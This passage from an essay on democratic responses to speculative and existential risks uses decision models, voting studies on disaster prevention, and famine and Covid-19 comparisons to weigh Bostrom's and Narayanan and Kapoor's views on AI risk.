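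Their conclusion is therefore too broad if it means that governments should ignore AI risk until someone can measure it. The AI Futures Project, in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, objects to treating "speculative" risks as a separate, low-priority category. An unprecedented danger has no past cases by definition, so governments that took their absence as a reason for inaction would never prevent the first one.

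### The value of waiting to learn

Waiting may bring a government better evidence, and the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed in 1974 that this can be worth a great deal when a decision is irreversible. Imagine a dam that would bring benefits of 100 but flood a canyon. The canyon may turn out to be worth 20 or 160, with equal chances, and the government will know which in a year. The canyon's expected worth is 90, so building now gives an expected gain of 10. Suppose a year's delay reduces the dam's benefits by 5. If the canyon is worth 20, the government builds and gains 75. If it is worth 160, the government leaves it alone and gains nothing. The expected gain from waiting is therefore 37.5, almost four times the gain from building now, because the government can avoid a mistake it could never reverse.

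Arrow and Fisher's argument can count both for and against precautions against existential risk. Extinction is irreversible, which is a reason to hold back a dangerous technology until people understand it. But some precautions are irreversible too. A country can repeal a tax on greenhouse gases, but it cannot undo a war and may not be able to dismantle a surveillance state.

Another simple illustration shows when waiting makes sense. All the numbers are invented. A catastrophe with a loss of L will occur with probability p unless the government takes a precaution, which costs C and works perfectly. It can pay C now, or wait and pay only if a warning appears. If the catastrophe is coming, r is the chance that a warning arrives in time and the government acts on it. Acting now costs C. The expected cost of waiting is

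p[(1 − r)L + rC].

With probability p the danger is real. The government then either misses its chance and loses L, or heeds the warning and pays C. If the danger isn't real, waiting costs nothing. With p = 1 per cent, L = 1,000 and C = 5, acting now always costs 5, and the results are as follows:

| r, the chance of a warning in time that the government acts on | Expected cost of waiting | Cheaper choice |
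| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 10.00 | Act now |
| 0.25 | 7.51 | Act now |
| 0.5 | 5.03 | Almost equal |
| 0.75 | 2.54 | Wait |
| 0.9 | 1.05 | Wait |
| 1 | 0.05 | Wait |

Bostrom's argument applies to the top row, where r is zero because the first demonstration of the danger is the catastrophe itself. In that case, the government should act whenever the expected loss, pL, is greater than C. Someone who expects smaller accidents to give plenty of warning is assuming a value of r near the bottom of the table. That person and Bostrom could agree on the probability of catastrophe, its size and the cost of prevention, and still recommend opposite policies.

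How a democracy responds to warnings affects r, because a warning is useless if the government ignores it. If there is an 80 per cent chance of a warning in time and a 60 per cent chance that the government acts on it, r is 0.48, and acting now is slightly cheaper. A government that knows it is slow to respond therefore has a stronger reason to act early, though it may also be the least likely to do so. The actual value of r has to be estimated from evidence, and it probably varies a great deal between dangers.

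Relaxing one simplification may change little. If the precaution costs ten times as much after a warning, waiting with r = 0.9 costs only 1.45, up from 1.05, because the government would rarely have to pay. If the precaution still costs 5 but there is a 10 per cent chance of a false alarm when no danger exists, waiting costs about 1.54. Both changes together raise the cost of waiting to about 6.4, more than the 5 for acting now, because the government would sometimes pay the higher price after a false alarm. If the precaution eliminates only half the risk, acting now costs 5 for the precaution and another 5 in remaining expected loss. This is exactly the cost of waiting with r = 0, so a weak precaution may not be worth taking even in Bostrom's case.

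The size of the loss also matters a great deal. When L is far larger than C, waiting is better only if r is above roughly 1 − C/(pL). The break-even point is about 0.5 for a loss of 1,000, but with a loss of 100,000 the government would need a warning it could rely on more than 99.5 per cent of the time. People who count billions of future lives will therefore rarely think it safe to wait, while those who count only the living may find a fairly good warning system sufficient. If the probability is instead 0.1 per cent and the loss is 1,000, the expected loss from waiting is at most 1, and the government should wait even if no warning would come.

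Governments can also pay to increase r. Suppose a monitoring system costs 1 and raises r from 0.2 to 0.7. The system reduces the cost of waiting from about 8 to about 4, including its own price, which makes waiting better than acting now. The disease monitoring that Bostrom recommended would be one such system, and Sunstein's idea of buying an option works in much the same way.

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), from the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor argue for making reducing uncertainty a major goal of AI policy, and for building resilience so that society can cope with accidents and attacks. This is good advice for smaller dangers, but it helps much less against a danger with no early signs and no survivors, where there may be nothing to monitor and no chance to recover.

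### Too many dangers

A government rarely faces just one speculative danger. Wiener observes that people can imagine more catastrophes as they consider lower probabilities, with no limit as the probability approaches zero. A government that paid 5 for protection against each of a hundred dangers would spend 500, half the loss of 1,000 in the example.

Assessing dangers one at a time can give the wrong answer, because removing one helps only if none of the others causes extinction. Suppose there are a hundred independent dangers, each with a 1 per cent chance of causing extinction without warning, and that survival is worth 1,000 units and removing each danger costs 5. The chance of surviving all hundred is about 37 per cent. Removing one danger raises that chance by less than 0.4 percentage points, which is worth about 3.7, less than the precaution costs. Removing all of them is worth about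 634 and costs 500. Each precaution becomes worthwhile only once about thirty others are in place. An agency that assessed each danger separately, taking the other dangers as given, would reject every precaution, even though the whole programme was worth paying for.

This result depends heavily on the probabilities. If the true chance of each disaster is 0.1 per cent, the full programme still costs 500 but prevents an expected loss of only about 95. A bias that skews all the estimates the same way, such as the one Narayanan and Kapoor suspect, could therefore be extremely expensive. A government can partly protect itself by starting with precautions that work against several dangers at once, or that would be useful even if the danger proved imaginary. Preparing for ordinary epidemics meets both conditions.

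Rendall would limit the list to dangers with a well-understood mechanism and good reasons to think that acting is safer than doing nothing. He includes climate change and nuclear war, and thinks there are currently few others. For these he defends Jonas's rule of giving priority to gloomy forecasts, as a practical way to stop people from taking such gambles lightly. The rule would become far more restrictive if technology multiplied the dangers, but Rendall answers that extreme caution might then be the only reasonable policy, and that the fault would lie with technological development rather than the rule.

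His limit is sensible, but it excludes some of the cases that worry Bostrom. People who don't yet understand a technology may not know how it could go wrong. A government can reasonably demand less evidence to fund research on such a danger than to ban something.

Acting on too many dangers may also make the public stop listening. Wiener reports that Posner worried about false alarms for this reason. The scientist Jared Diamond, whose book *Collapse* Wiener discusses in the same review, replied in effect that a warning system sensitive enough to catch every real danger is bound to produce some false alarms. Both are right. If false alarms make voters less willing to respond next time, each one lowers r for the dangers that remain, an effect that a calculation for a single danger leaves out.

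### Imposing precautions on people who disagree

Even a precaution that passes every test so far may be unfair to citizens who think the danger is imaginary. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that in a liberal democracy, the state should not limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. A government that uses a forecaster's probability should be able to explain it to the public, especially when a policy imposes heavy burdens that fall much more on some people than on others. Their example is a ban on releasing AI models openly, which would deprive companies and users of something valuable because of a speculative risk.

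The demand for an explanation is reasonable, but it would be very hard to meet in Bostrom's example of the easily made nuclear bomb, where explaining the danger would spread it. The rule about reasonable disagreement also cannot settle the matter by itself. If a government allows the technology, citizens who reasonably believe that it could kill them have to live with that risk without being asked for their consent, and they too can say that the state is acting on beliefs they reject.

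The argument that a state needs a stronger justification for restricting people than for leaving them alone is serious when people risk only their own lives, but much weaker when they endanger others. Governments forbid drunk driving without waiting to see which drivers will crash, but they have plenty of evidence of how dangerous it is. With a speculative technology, disagreement about the facts is likely to last, and as Dahl argued about nuclear weapons, experts have no special authority over how much risk a country should accept.

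A fair decision procedure can help where people will never agree on how likely a catastrophe is. Citizens who think their country has no enemies still pay for its army if a majority votes for one, and they can campaign to change the policy. Taxes for asteroid searches or disease monitoring seem no harder to justify. Rules for a few dangerous laboratories demand more of particular people, but those people are creating the risk, and they can challenge the rules in court. Universal surveillance is much harder to defend, because it restricts everybody and could weaken the opposition that might repeal it.

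Compensation can sometimes stop a project without settling the disagreement about its danger. Suppose a company would lose 5 by abandoning a project it considers perfectly safe. Everyone else thinks the project has a 1 per cent chance of causing a loss of 1,000, so they expect to gain 10 if it stops. A payment of 7 would leave both sides better off by their own estimates. This works best when there are only a few developers. Otherwise, other companies may start dangerous projects in the hope of being paid to stop.

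In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), also from the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor return to the disadvantages of extraordinary intervention, such as restrictions on what companies can release, and suggest ways to improve resilience without it. They acknowledge that governments have been reluctant to invest in resilience. A plan that depends on resilience would leave citizens exposed to the danger if governments never funded it.

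The people of a country that Bostrom's coalition attacks have none of these safeguards. They cannot vote in the attacking countries, and any compensation would arrive after the war. Bostrom's justification for the attack depends heavily on his assumption that doing nothing would lead to existential catastrophe "with high probability". If the danger had only a 1 per cent chance of being real, an attack with the same chance of starting an all-out nuclear war might save nobody, and it would certainly kill some of the people it was supposed to protect.

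## Whether voters reward prevention

Even a precaution that is clearly worth its cost needs a government willing to pay for it. If voters won't pay for protection against harm they have not seen, politicians who want to be re-elected have little reason to provide it, and Bostrom's worry about democracies is largely justified. If voters do want protection, some other obstacle is in the way, and it may be easier to fix. Candidates rarely campaign on existential risks, so political scientists have mostly studied the question using natural disasters such as floods and storms. Governments can spend money on preventing harm from these disasters, which many studies call preparedness, or on relief afterwards.

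### Votes for relief but not for prevention

In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, Healy and Malhotra (2009) estimated how natural disaster damage and federal spending on disaster relief and prevention affected the vote share of the president's party in American counties. They studied the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. Relief included payments to farmers for lost crops and grants for clearing debris, while prevention included flood control, training for firefighters and planning for earthquakes. For each county, they totaled the damage and each kind of spending over the three years before an election.

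Their statistical model controls for each county's usual support for the incumbent party, the national swing in each election, and the party's previous result in the county. The estimates therefore come from comparing counties where spending rose by more than usual with counties where it did not.

When relief spending in a county rose from $1 to $10 per person, the president's party gained about 0.77 percentage points there, or one extra vote for every $27,000. The estimated effect of prevention spending was slightly negative, but too close to zero to distinguish from no effect. Its margin of error is fairly small, so the same rise in prevention spending could plausibly have gained the party at most about 0.1 points.

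Government spending largely fit these results. Between 1985 and 2004, natural disasters caused an average of $16.5 billion of damage a year. The federal government spent about $3 billion a year on relief and $195 million a year on prevention. Counties received about 1.8 per cent more relief for each extra percentage point of the vote they had given the president's party at the previous election. Prevention spending showed no such pattern.

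The study was observational, so counties that received a lot of relief may have differed from others in ways the model missed. But the results barely changed when Healy and Malhotra allowed for income, race and spending in neighbouring counties.

Prevention is politically easier when voters ignore it than when they punish it. Based on these figures, a president could have spent a few more dollars per person on prevention without losing votes. But the extra spending would not have won votes either, while spending the same money on relief could have.

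Healy and Malhotra tested several explanations for why voters don't reward prevention. Because prevention can take years, they checked whether voters were giving the credit to the wrong president, but projects that began and ended within one presidential term won no more votes than the rest. They also tested whether voters had short memories, and found that spending in the year before an election had much the same effect as spending over three years. Finally, they tested whether voters noticed only large projects, and found no size above which prevention began to win votes.

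The best-supported explanation was that voters reward money paid to individuals, since relief paid directly to people won votes but relief spent on shared needs, such as clearing debris, did not. Only 0.4 per cent of prevention spending went to individuals, too little to test whether voters would reward prevention in that form, such as grants to strengthen their roofs. Voters may therefore favour relief over prevention partly because more of it is paid to individuals. Protection against extinction is entirely a public good, so politicians could not win votes for it through such payments.

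### What a dollar of prevention saves

Healy and Malhotra also estimated the cost of this neglect. In their data, a 1 per cent increase in prevention spending over two election cycles was associated with a 0.105 per cent fall in damage during the next cycle. Damage averaged $47 billion per cycle, so the saving was about $49.4 million. The extra spending was about $6.7 million, which gives a saving of $7.37 per dollar in a single cycle.

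A flood wall lasts longer than four years, but it wears out, and future savings are worth less today. Healy and Malhotra assumed an interest rate of 4 per cent and wear of 6 per cent a year. The first cycle's savings count for $5.00, and each later cycle's count for about two-thirds as much as those of the cycle before, so the total is roughly $5.00 + $3.40 + $2.30 and so on, or about $15.

The $15 figure is much less certain than it looks. The margin of error in the first step alone means that the saving in a single cycle could be anywhere from about $1.60 to $13. The figure is also an average, and if governments fund the most useful projects first, each further dollar will save less than the one before. Even so, prevention would still be a good investment if it were several times less effective than the central estimate. Healy and Malhotra calculate that spending an extra $1 per person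 in 2000 would have cost $291 million and left Americans about $4 billion better off.

### What people say they want

Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024) point out in *The Politics of Disaster Prevention* that many political scientists confused what voters reward with what they want when they concluded from results like these that the public doesn't care about prevention. They asked people directly what they wanted, surveying 2,932 American adults in 2021 and another 2,104 in 2023. Neither sample was random, though they used quotas and weights to match the population.

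The survey explained the difference between prevention and relief, and reminded people that spending much more might require a tax increase. In 2021, 69 per cent wanted the government to put prevention first and 20 per cent relief. About 68 per cent wanted more spending on prevention, compared with 60 per cent for relief. Clear majorities of Trump voters, people with little trust in government, and people who doubted the need to rely on experts also put prevention first.

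People might say they favour prevention simply because it sounds responsible. To check, the researchers asked them to write down whatever came to mind about disaster spending before mentioning prevention. About 30 per cent brought up prevention and 33 per cent brought up relief. The researchers also tested how firmly people held their views. On a scale from 0 to 1, support for putting prevention first was 0.80 among people who had read only arguments for it and 0.72 among those who had also read arguments for relief. Support for putting relief first fell by a similar amount, from 0.61 to 0.55, after people read the arguments for prevention.

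The most relevant test for politicians involved an imaginary governor running for re-election. Each person rated four versions of her, two who had or had not increased spending on prevention, and two who had or had not increased spending on relief. The governors who spent more had raised taxes and cut other programmes to pay for it. Extra spending on prevention raised people's likelihood of voting for her by 0.129 on a scale from 0 to 1, while extra spending on relief raised it by 0.039. The share who would "definitely" vote for her rose by 9.9 percentage points for prevention and by 1.5 for relief.

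Gilens and colleagues also looked at real votes. They found twelve state ballot measures between 1990 and 2022 that dealt only with preventing or preparing for natural disasters. Legislatures had put eleven of these to voters at general elections, and voters approved nine (82 per cent), compared with 75 per cent of all measures referred in this way. This evidence is encouraging but thin, because one more defeat would have lowered the rate to 73 per cent. Some of the votes also took place soon after a disaster.

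### Whether both findings can be right

The two results conflict only if voters know what their politicians have spent. The survey told people about the governor's record, but a real voter may not know that the federal government paid for a flood wall in her county. Gilens and colleagues think this is a likely explanation. They also cite research by Sarah Anderson, Rob DeLeo and Kristin Taylor, who found that state legislators wrongly believe their constituents care more about relief than prevention. A politician who believes that has little reason to publicise her work on prevention, so voters never hear of it or reward it.

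By a rough calculation, the survey and the election data are compatible if few voters know about prevention spending. Suppose that hearing about it makes a person 13 percentage points more likely to vote for the incumbent, as the survey suggests if its scale is read as a probability. If one voter in a hundred hears about it, the incumbent gains 0.13 points. That is close to the largest gain within Healy and Malhotra's margin of error for a rise in prevention spending from $1 to $10 per person. The survey probably exaggerates the effect, since respondents knew almost nothing else about the governor. If the true effect were 2 points, about six voters in a hundred could know about the spending without a clear result appearing in the election data.

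Voters may also favour prevention without letting it decide their vote. In a presidential election, it competes with the economy, abortion, the candidates' characters and other issues. This may be why voters who ignore prevention in presidential elections approve it in referendums, where they vote on it alone.

One tentative finding suggests that publicity can help. In the late 1990s, the Federal Emergency Management Agency gave 57 communities grants of $500,000 or $1 million for prevention through Project Impact, a programme that involved local businesses and community leaders. Healy and Malhotra found that the Democrats, who held the presidency, did 1.9 points better between 1996 and 2000 in counties with the programme than in others. They treat this as only suggestive because the counties may have differed in other ways.

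Both sets of findings are probably right within their scope, since voters can want prevention and still give politicians no reason to provide it. This is a mixed result for Bostrom's argument. It weakens the claim that the public will not support prevention, at least for familiar disasters, but a politician who cares only about the next election would behave in much the same way whether or not the claim is true. The remedy would be different, though, because voters who already want prevention need information about who is providing it rather than persuasion.

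### Whether people have to live through a disaster first

If people need to see a danger before they will pay for protection, those who have lived through disasters should be more willing to pay than those who haven't. Bechtel and Mannino tested this in *Ready When the Big One Comes* (2021), using an online survey that asked 2,618 American citizens to divide $100 million between preparing for disasters and providing relief. The median person gave 48 per cent to prevention. Bechtel and Mannino stress that this is less than half, while Gilens and colleagues, citing the same figure, stress that it is a far larger share than the government spends on prevention.

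Experience of disaster made no clear difference. People whose households had suffered badly from a disaster in the past ten years gave prevention about the same share as everyone else. To avoid relying on people's memories, Bechtel and Mannino also used records of disaster damage and injuries in each person's county, and found the same result. Patience predicted support for prevention better. The most patient people gave prevention about $2 million more than the least patient, and were noticeably more supportive of building a dam to protect a town from floods.

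Gilens and colleagues found that people who had suffered in a natural disaster, or whose close friends had, were slightly more supportive of spending on prevention, by about 0.06 on a 0 to 1 scale. But these people also wanted more relief, and they were no more likely than others to put prevention first.

Bechtel and Mannino then told a randomly chosen group that experts say preparation strongly reduces damage, and that more of it could have cut the cost of Hurricane Katrina from $100 billion to $7 billion. This group allocated $5.25 million more to prevention than people who were not told this, or about 12 per cent more. The effect was about the same for Republicans and Democrats. A reminder that the government could provide relief had no effect, which suggests that people already had relief in mind.

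A second experiment varied the price of the dam, which would reduce the damage from each flood by $20 million. Average support was about 63 out of 100 when the dam cost $14 million and only about 5 points higher when it cost $2 million. Respondents read that the river flooded once every ten years, so even the expensive dam would pay for itself in about seven years on average. Most people seemed to judge correctly that the dam was worth building, but they gave little weight to how good a bargain it was.

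In these results, a short explanation had more effect than living through a disaster. This counts against the idea that people learn about prevention mainly from personal misfortune, and gives some support to Bostrom's plan to explain dangers in advance. But the explanation relied on Katrina, which everybody in the survey had probably heard of. An argument that cites a famous disaster may be much more persuasive than one about something that has never happened.

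Comparing people in damaged counties with people elsewhere would also miss most of any nationwide change in opinion after a disaster. When a hurricane is on television, people far away also see what is at stake. In January 2005, experts were calling the flood defences in California's Central Valley a "ticking time bomb", but large-scale action came only after Katrina struck Louisiana that August. The following year, 64 per cent of California's voters approved a $4.1 billion bond for flood control, and its supporters used Katrina as their main argument. In Los Angeles County, which would get little direct benefit, 67 per cent voted for it.

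The change may not last. In late 2006, 30 per cent of New Orleans residents named repairing the levees and flood walls as one of the top two priorities for rebuilding. By mid-2008, only 2 per cent of the city's voters named hurricane protection as their top concern, though the polls asked different questions, so the real fall was probably smaller. In a conference paper, Heerma van Voss of Radboud University describes a similar "boom-and-bust" cycle, in which a major crisis produces a surge of spending on prevention instead of a steady programme. Smaller disasters may not produce even a surge. In Healy and Malhotra's data, counties that suffered more damage did not receive significantly more money for prevention.

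### Why people discount future benefits

People may give a future benefit less weight because they are impatient or because they doubt it will arrive. Bechtel and Mannino draw on work by the political scientists Alan Jacobs and Scott Matthews to give two reasons for this doubt. A distant problem is usually more uncertain, which makes it harder to judge whether a policy will help. People also discount a promised benefit if they don't trust the officials who are supposed to deliver it.

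Doubt that a programme will last can lower its value to voters more than impatience does. Suppose a programme is meant to deliver a benefit worth 100 in twenty years. A voter who discounts the future by 3 per cent a year values it at about 55 today. If she also thinks each of the next five governments has a 20 per cent chance of cancelling the programme, she gives it only a 33 per cent chance of lasting and values it at about 18. A law that made the programme hard to cancel would raise her valuation a great deal, even if she were no more patient.

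The evidence on trust is mixed. Bechtel and Mannino found that patience predicted support for prevention but trust in politicians did not. In the survey by Gilens and colleagues, people who trusted the government supported prevention more, but even the least trusting put it first. Gilens and colleagues also cite work suggesting that people discount uncertain future consequences much less for environmental policy than for their own finances, so people who neglect their pensions may still be fairly patient about public policy.

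Voters' doubts about whether prevention worked are harder to resolve when the risk is existential. Residents can see whether a flood wall held during a storm, but if a government spends money on preventing an engineered pandemic and none occurs, voters cannot tell whether the spending prevented one, was wasted, or addressed a danger that never existed.

### A model of the ambitious politician

Politicians may neglect prevention even when voters want it and think clearly about it. Fox and Van Weelden (2015), in *Hoping for the best, unprepared for the worst*, model a policymaker who wants to keep her job. Voters cannot observe her ability or whether she is working on prevention, so they judge her ability by how things turn out and decide on that basis whether to keep her. Voters would be better off if she worked on preventing a catastrophic crisis, but if the crisis is rare enough, she works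 instead on things that make her look good when it does not occur.

In a simplified version with invented numbers, half of all politicians are able, and the politician in office chooses between working on ordinary public services and working on prevention. If she works on services, they turn out well 80 per cent of the time if she is able and 40 per cent if she is not. Voters who see good services put the chance that she is able at two in three and keep her, while those who see bad services put it at one in four and replace her with an untested challenger, who has an even chance of being able. Averaged over both kinds of politician, her chance of re-election is 60 per cent. If she works on prevention, services turn out well only 40 per cent of the time.

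In a crisis, voters forget about services and judge her on how well she handles it. An unprepared politician handles it well 20 per cent of the time on average, and a prepared one 60 per cent. Able politicians do somewhat better than others, so voters keep anyone who does well and replace anyone who doesn't. Her chances of re-election are as follows:

| What she works on | If no crisis occurs | If a crisis occurs |
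| --- | --- | --- |
| Services | 60% | 20% |
| Prevention | 40% | 60% |

Suppose that an incumbent faces a 1 per cent chance of a crisis during her term. Her overall chance of re-election is then 59.6 per cent if she works on services and 40.2 per cent if she works on prevention, so she chooses services. Prevention is the better choice for her only if the chance of a crisis is above one in three.

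Voters would choose differently from the politician. Suppose they value good services at 10 and avoiding a badly handled crisis at 10,000. Working on services makes good services 20 percentage points more likely, which is worth about 2 to voters. Working on prevention makes a crisis 40 points more likely to go well, which is worth about 40 if the chance of a crisis is 1 per cent. Voters would want prevention whenever that chance was above about 0.05 per cent. Between there and one in three, the politician works on services when voters would want prevention.

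The size of the catastrophe does not affect the politician's decision. If a badly handled crisis did ten times as much harm, voters would want prevention at a tenth of the probability, but her threshold would still be one in three, because the worst that voters can do is replace her. This is a version of Wiener's point about underdeterrence. A real politician would also care about her own life, and perhaps about other people's, so the model exaggerates. But it explains how a country of sensible voters could be unprepared for the worst dangers in particular.

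The problem arises only if voters can't see what a leader is doing. If an independent auditor published a reliable report on each government's preparations, voters could reward prevention directly, as survey respondents did when they learned about the governor's record.

### A model in which voters punish prevention

*Preventing Prevention* (Gailmard and Patty, 2019) models elections in which politicians know their own motives and voters do not. Fully rational voters in this model are certain that incumbents spend too little on prevention for the voters' own good, yet they re-elect those incumbents at very high rates. They would also punish an incumbent who spent more.

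The reason has to do with trust. Gilens and colleagues describe the model as one in which voters fear that prevention spending invites abuse, which is plausible because it is hard to monitor. The logic goes roughly like this:

1. Some politicians want to serve the public and others want to channel money to their friends, and voters can't tell which is which.
2. A contract for flood defences gives a dishonest politician a good opportunity, since years may pass before a flood tests the work.
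3. Dishonest politicians are therefore keener to spend heavily on prevention, so voters who see heavy spending have reason to suspect the person responsible.
4. Honest politicians foresee this and spend less than they think is right. Dishonest ones do the same to avoid suspicion.
5. Everyone underspends. Voters know it, but they have no reason to think that a challenger would do better, so they re-elect the incumbent.

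Invented numbers can illustrate the third step. Suppose 80 per cent of politicians are honest, and an honest politician would spend heavily 10 per cent of the time and a dishonest one 90 per cent of the time. A voter who sees heavy spending should conclude that there is a 69 per cent chance the politician is dishonest. Voting against her is then reasonable, even if the spending was a good idea.

Both models suggest that Healy and Malhotra were too quick to call voters myopic. Ashworth, Bueno de Mesquita and Friedenberg make a similar point about hurricanes in *Learning about Voter Rationality*. A hurricane shows voters how well the government had prepared, so even rational voters may turn against an incumbent after one. Many researchers have instead taken the votes that incumbents often lose after natural disasters as proof that voters blame politicians for the weather. In the paper's simplest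 example, voters expect the incumbent to be better than the challenger and re-elect her if there is no storm. If there is one, they learn whether she was prepared, and replace her if she was not.

Fox and Van Weelden's model implies that telling voters how much a politician spends on prevention should help her, while Gailmard and Patty's implies that it should hurt her unless voters can also check that the money was well spent. The evidence so far favours Fox and Van Weelden. People in the survey rewarded the governor who spent more on prevention, and they did not find the risk of corruption an especially good reason to prefer relief. But the survey is not a decisive test, because it gave them no particular reason to suspect her, whereas a real opponent probably would.

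### From floods to extinction

All of this evidence concerns dangers that people have already seen, at least on television. The 69 per cent of Americans who say that prevention should come first are thinking of floods, fires and epidemics, so their answers show little about how they would respond to a danger they knew only from arguments. Visibility seems to matter somewhat even for familiar disasters. Between 2021 and 2023, as the Covid-19 pandemic faded from the news, the share who wanted more spending on prevention fell by 6.6 percentage points, twice as much as the share who wanted more spending on relief, though a majority still wanted more for prevention.

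Relief is also not an option when a disaster would leave no survivors. This removes the form of spending that politicians find most rewarding, but prevention would still compete with schools, hospitals and tax cuts. A preference for flood walls over payments to flood victims is not evidence that people would prefer asteroid searches to hospitals.

After an ordinary disaster, voters can also replace politicians who were unprepared, but no election would follow an extinction. Voters may still support preventing existential risks. They have more to lose personally than in a distant flood, and Gilens and colleagues suggest that people support prevention mostly because they want to avoid human suffering and spend public money wisely. Both motives could extend to dangers that nobody has seen.

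Voters' failure to reward prevention probably carries over to existential risks better than their support for it does. Voters who don't notice a flood wall are even less likely to notice laboratory inspections. It is unclear whether they would support the inspections if they knew about them, and the answer could differ for each danger.

### A study that would settle it

A survey could test the effect of visibility by describing several programmes that would save the same expected number of lives at the same cost. One would protect against floods, one against a pandemic like Covid-19, and others against dangers that have never occurred, such as an engineered virus that could end civilisation. Researchers would randomly assign each respondent to read about a candidate proposing one of the programmes. The candidates would also have realistic positions on other issues and face opponents who attacked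 the spending. Much lower support for the programmes against unprecedented dangers would be strong evidence for Bostrom's claim.

Surveys cannot show how people vote, so the researchers would also need an experiment in real elections. They could find towns whose governments had recently paid for some form of prevention and, before the next local election, send voters in a randomly chosen half of those towns an accurate account of what was done. If incumbents did better in those towns than in the others, the problem would be mostly a lack of information. If they did worse, Gailmard and Patty's model would look more convincing. If there was no difference, voters probably don't care enough about prevention for it to affect their choice.

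The experiment would have to be large. If the incumbent's vote share typically varies by about 5 percentage points between similar towns, the researchers would need roughly 400 towns in each half to have a good chance of detecting a 1-point effect. They could reduce the number of towns by sending the letters to randomly chosen neighbourhoods within each one. Finding enough towns that had spent money on preventing something no voter had seen would be harder.

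## Whether other systems of government do better

A democracy that neglects prevention could still be the best system available. Some researchers have compared how democracies and autocracies deal with famine, disease and climate change. Others have simulated the problem on a small scale in laboratory experiments.

### Famine

Sen argued that democratic governments prevent famine because they fear elections and a free press. The World Peace Foundation's *Democracy's Famine Prevention Record in Post-Colonial Africa* tests this claim on 22 famines. Thirteen struck closed autocracies, which hold no meaningful elections, and eight struck autocracies whose elections were not free. One struck an electoral democracy, Nigeria in 2016, and none struck a liberal democracy, which also has the rule of law and other strong institutions. The classification comes from Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem), a research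 project that asks experts to rate each country's institutions.

The count does not adjust for other differences between these countries. Seventeen of the famines happened during conflicts, including Nigeria's, where Boko Haram insurgents were destroying food supplies. Liberal democracy has also been rare in Africa. The data cover about 2,500 country-years, and famines began in just under 1 per cent of them. If liberal democracies accounted for 100 of those country-years (an invented figure) and were no safer than other countries, they would still have a 41 per cent chance of having no famines.

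In *Famine Mortality, Rational Political Inactivity, and International Food Aid*, Plümper and Neumayer (2007) studied 130 developing countries from 1972 to 2000, rating democracy by Freedom House's political rights score and the Polity index. Nine deadly famines struck democracies, killing an average of 43,000 people, and 26 struck autocracies, killing an average of 82,000. Slightly less than a third of the countries were democratic, so democracies had nearly their proportional share of famines. The averages depend heavily on single disasters. Bangladesh's 1974 famine killed an estimated 1.5 million people, and without it the average for autocracies would be about 25,000, lower than for democracies.

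Their statistical model is better evidence because it controls for income, civil war, population, rainfall, food aid and the share of people affected. Each extra point on the seven-point political rights scale was associated with about 54 per cent fewer deaths. The model leaves out North Korea's famine of the 1990s because the data were incomplete, and this omission probably makes autocracies look better than they were.

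The worst famine that Plümper and Neumayer attribute to a democracy killed an estimated 250,000 people in Sudan in 1988. The World Peace Foundation lists only one famine in a democracy, in Nigeria, so Sen's claim that famines do not occur in functioning democracies depends partly on what counts as a democracy or a famine.

Plümper and Neumayer explain these exceptions by noting that famine relief costs everyone else money. A government that wants to stay popular may do nothing if the victims are a small minority. In the Indian state of Bihar, the government refused to declare a famine before an election in 1967. It lost, and its successor declared one. Official figures, which are unreliable, imply about 50,000 extra deaths in 1966 and about 175,000 in 1967. Elections can therefore delay the response to a disaster that is already happening.

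Democracies seem to cope better with a sudden shortage. In *Hunger rises as food aid falls*, Gamso examined 110 countries between 2000 and 2020 and found that hunger increased in autocracies after sharp cuts in food aid, but not in democracies. The share of undernourished people rose by 2 percentage points in Eswatini, an absolute monarchy, after a cut in 2010, but fell by about 3 points in democratic Mongolia after a cut in 2007.

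### Covid-19

Official death figures from the pandemic are a poor basis for comparing autocracies with democracies. An article in Transforming Society describes an "autocratic advantage" in deaths up to September 2020. But Neumayer and Plümper (2022) point out in *Does ‘Data fudging’ explain the autocratic advantage?* that an autocracy can undercount deaths more easily because it can stop the media from reporting the evidence. Turkmenistan had not reported a single case almost two years into the pandemic. In Belarus, hacked passport data suggested that the true toll over one year was about 14 times the official one.

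Researchers therefore prefer excess mortality, meaning deaths above the number expected from earlier years. In *Fighting the Disease or Manipulating the Data?*, Knutsen and Kolvani (2022) compared estimates of excess mortality with official figures up to September 2021. They counted a country as relatively democratic if it scored at least 0.5 on V-Dem's 0-to-1 index of electoral democracy. The totals in this table are sums of their averages.

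| Deaths per 100,000 people | Democracies | Autocracies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| In official figures | 116 | 39 |
| Missing from official figures | 51 | 152 |
| Estimated total | About 167 | About 191 |

Official figures made democracies look three times as deadly as autocracies, but estimates of total deaths differ little between the two. The difference was clearer among states with high capacity, where democracies had fewer deaths than autocracies. Knutsen and Kolvani measured capacity mainly by how impartially officials follow the law. Free elections can do little to stop a virus if the government cannot carry out its policies.

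Using excess mortality still leaves a problem with the data. Where governments published too little, *The Economist* estimated deaths with an algorithm whose 121 inputs included V-Dem's ratings. Knutsen and Kolvani warn that this could influence the correlations.

*Democratic quality and excess mortality during the COVID-19 pandemic* (Martín-Martín, Correa and colleagues, 2024) found a stronger relationship between democracy and lower excess mortality in 80 countries in 2020. It used the Economist Intelligence Unit's democracy index and adjusted for income, health spending, age, excess weight, temperature and links to the world economy. Excess deaths averaged 923 per million people, and each extra point on the ten-point scale for democratic political culture was associated with about 327 fewer. But only ten of the countries were authoritarian, and the index also rates how well the government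 functions, so the result may partly reflect competent administration.

Two newer studies differ on how general the advantage is. *Does Democracy Save Lives?* (2025) accounts for deaths in one country leading to more deaths in its neighbours, and finds lower excess mortality in more liberal democracies. *Democracy's crisis advantage seems conditional*, a 2026 preprint, finds a clear advantage only on islands. The preprint uses V-Dem's index of liberal democracy and age-adjusted excess mortality for 2020 and 2021, and controls for income, population and preparedness for epidemics.

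If the model predicts 200 excess deaths per 100,000 people in a place, raising that place's democracy score by half the scale would reduce the prediction to about 24 on an island and 177 elsewhere. The island estimate comes from only 29 places. For the other 134, the margin of error runs from about 123 deaths to 245, so more democracy could have helped or hurt. The difference between islands and other places may arise because closing the border works much better on an island, which makes a government's decisions matter more.

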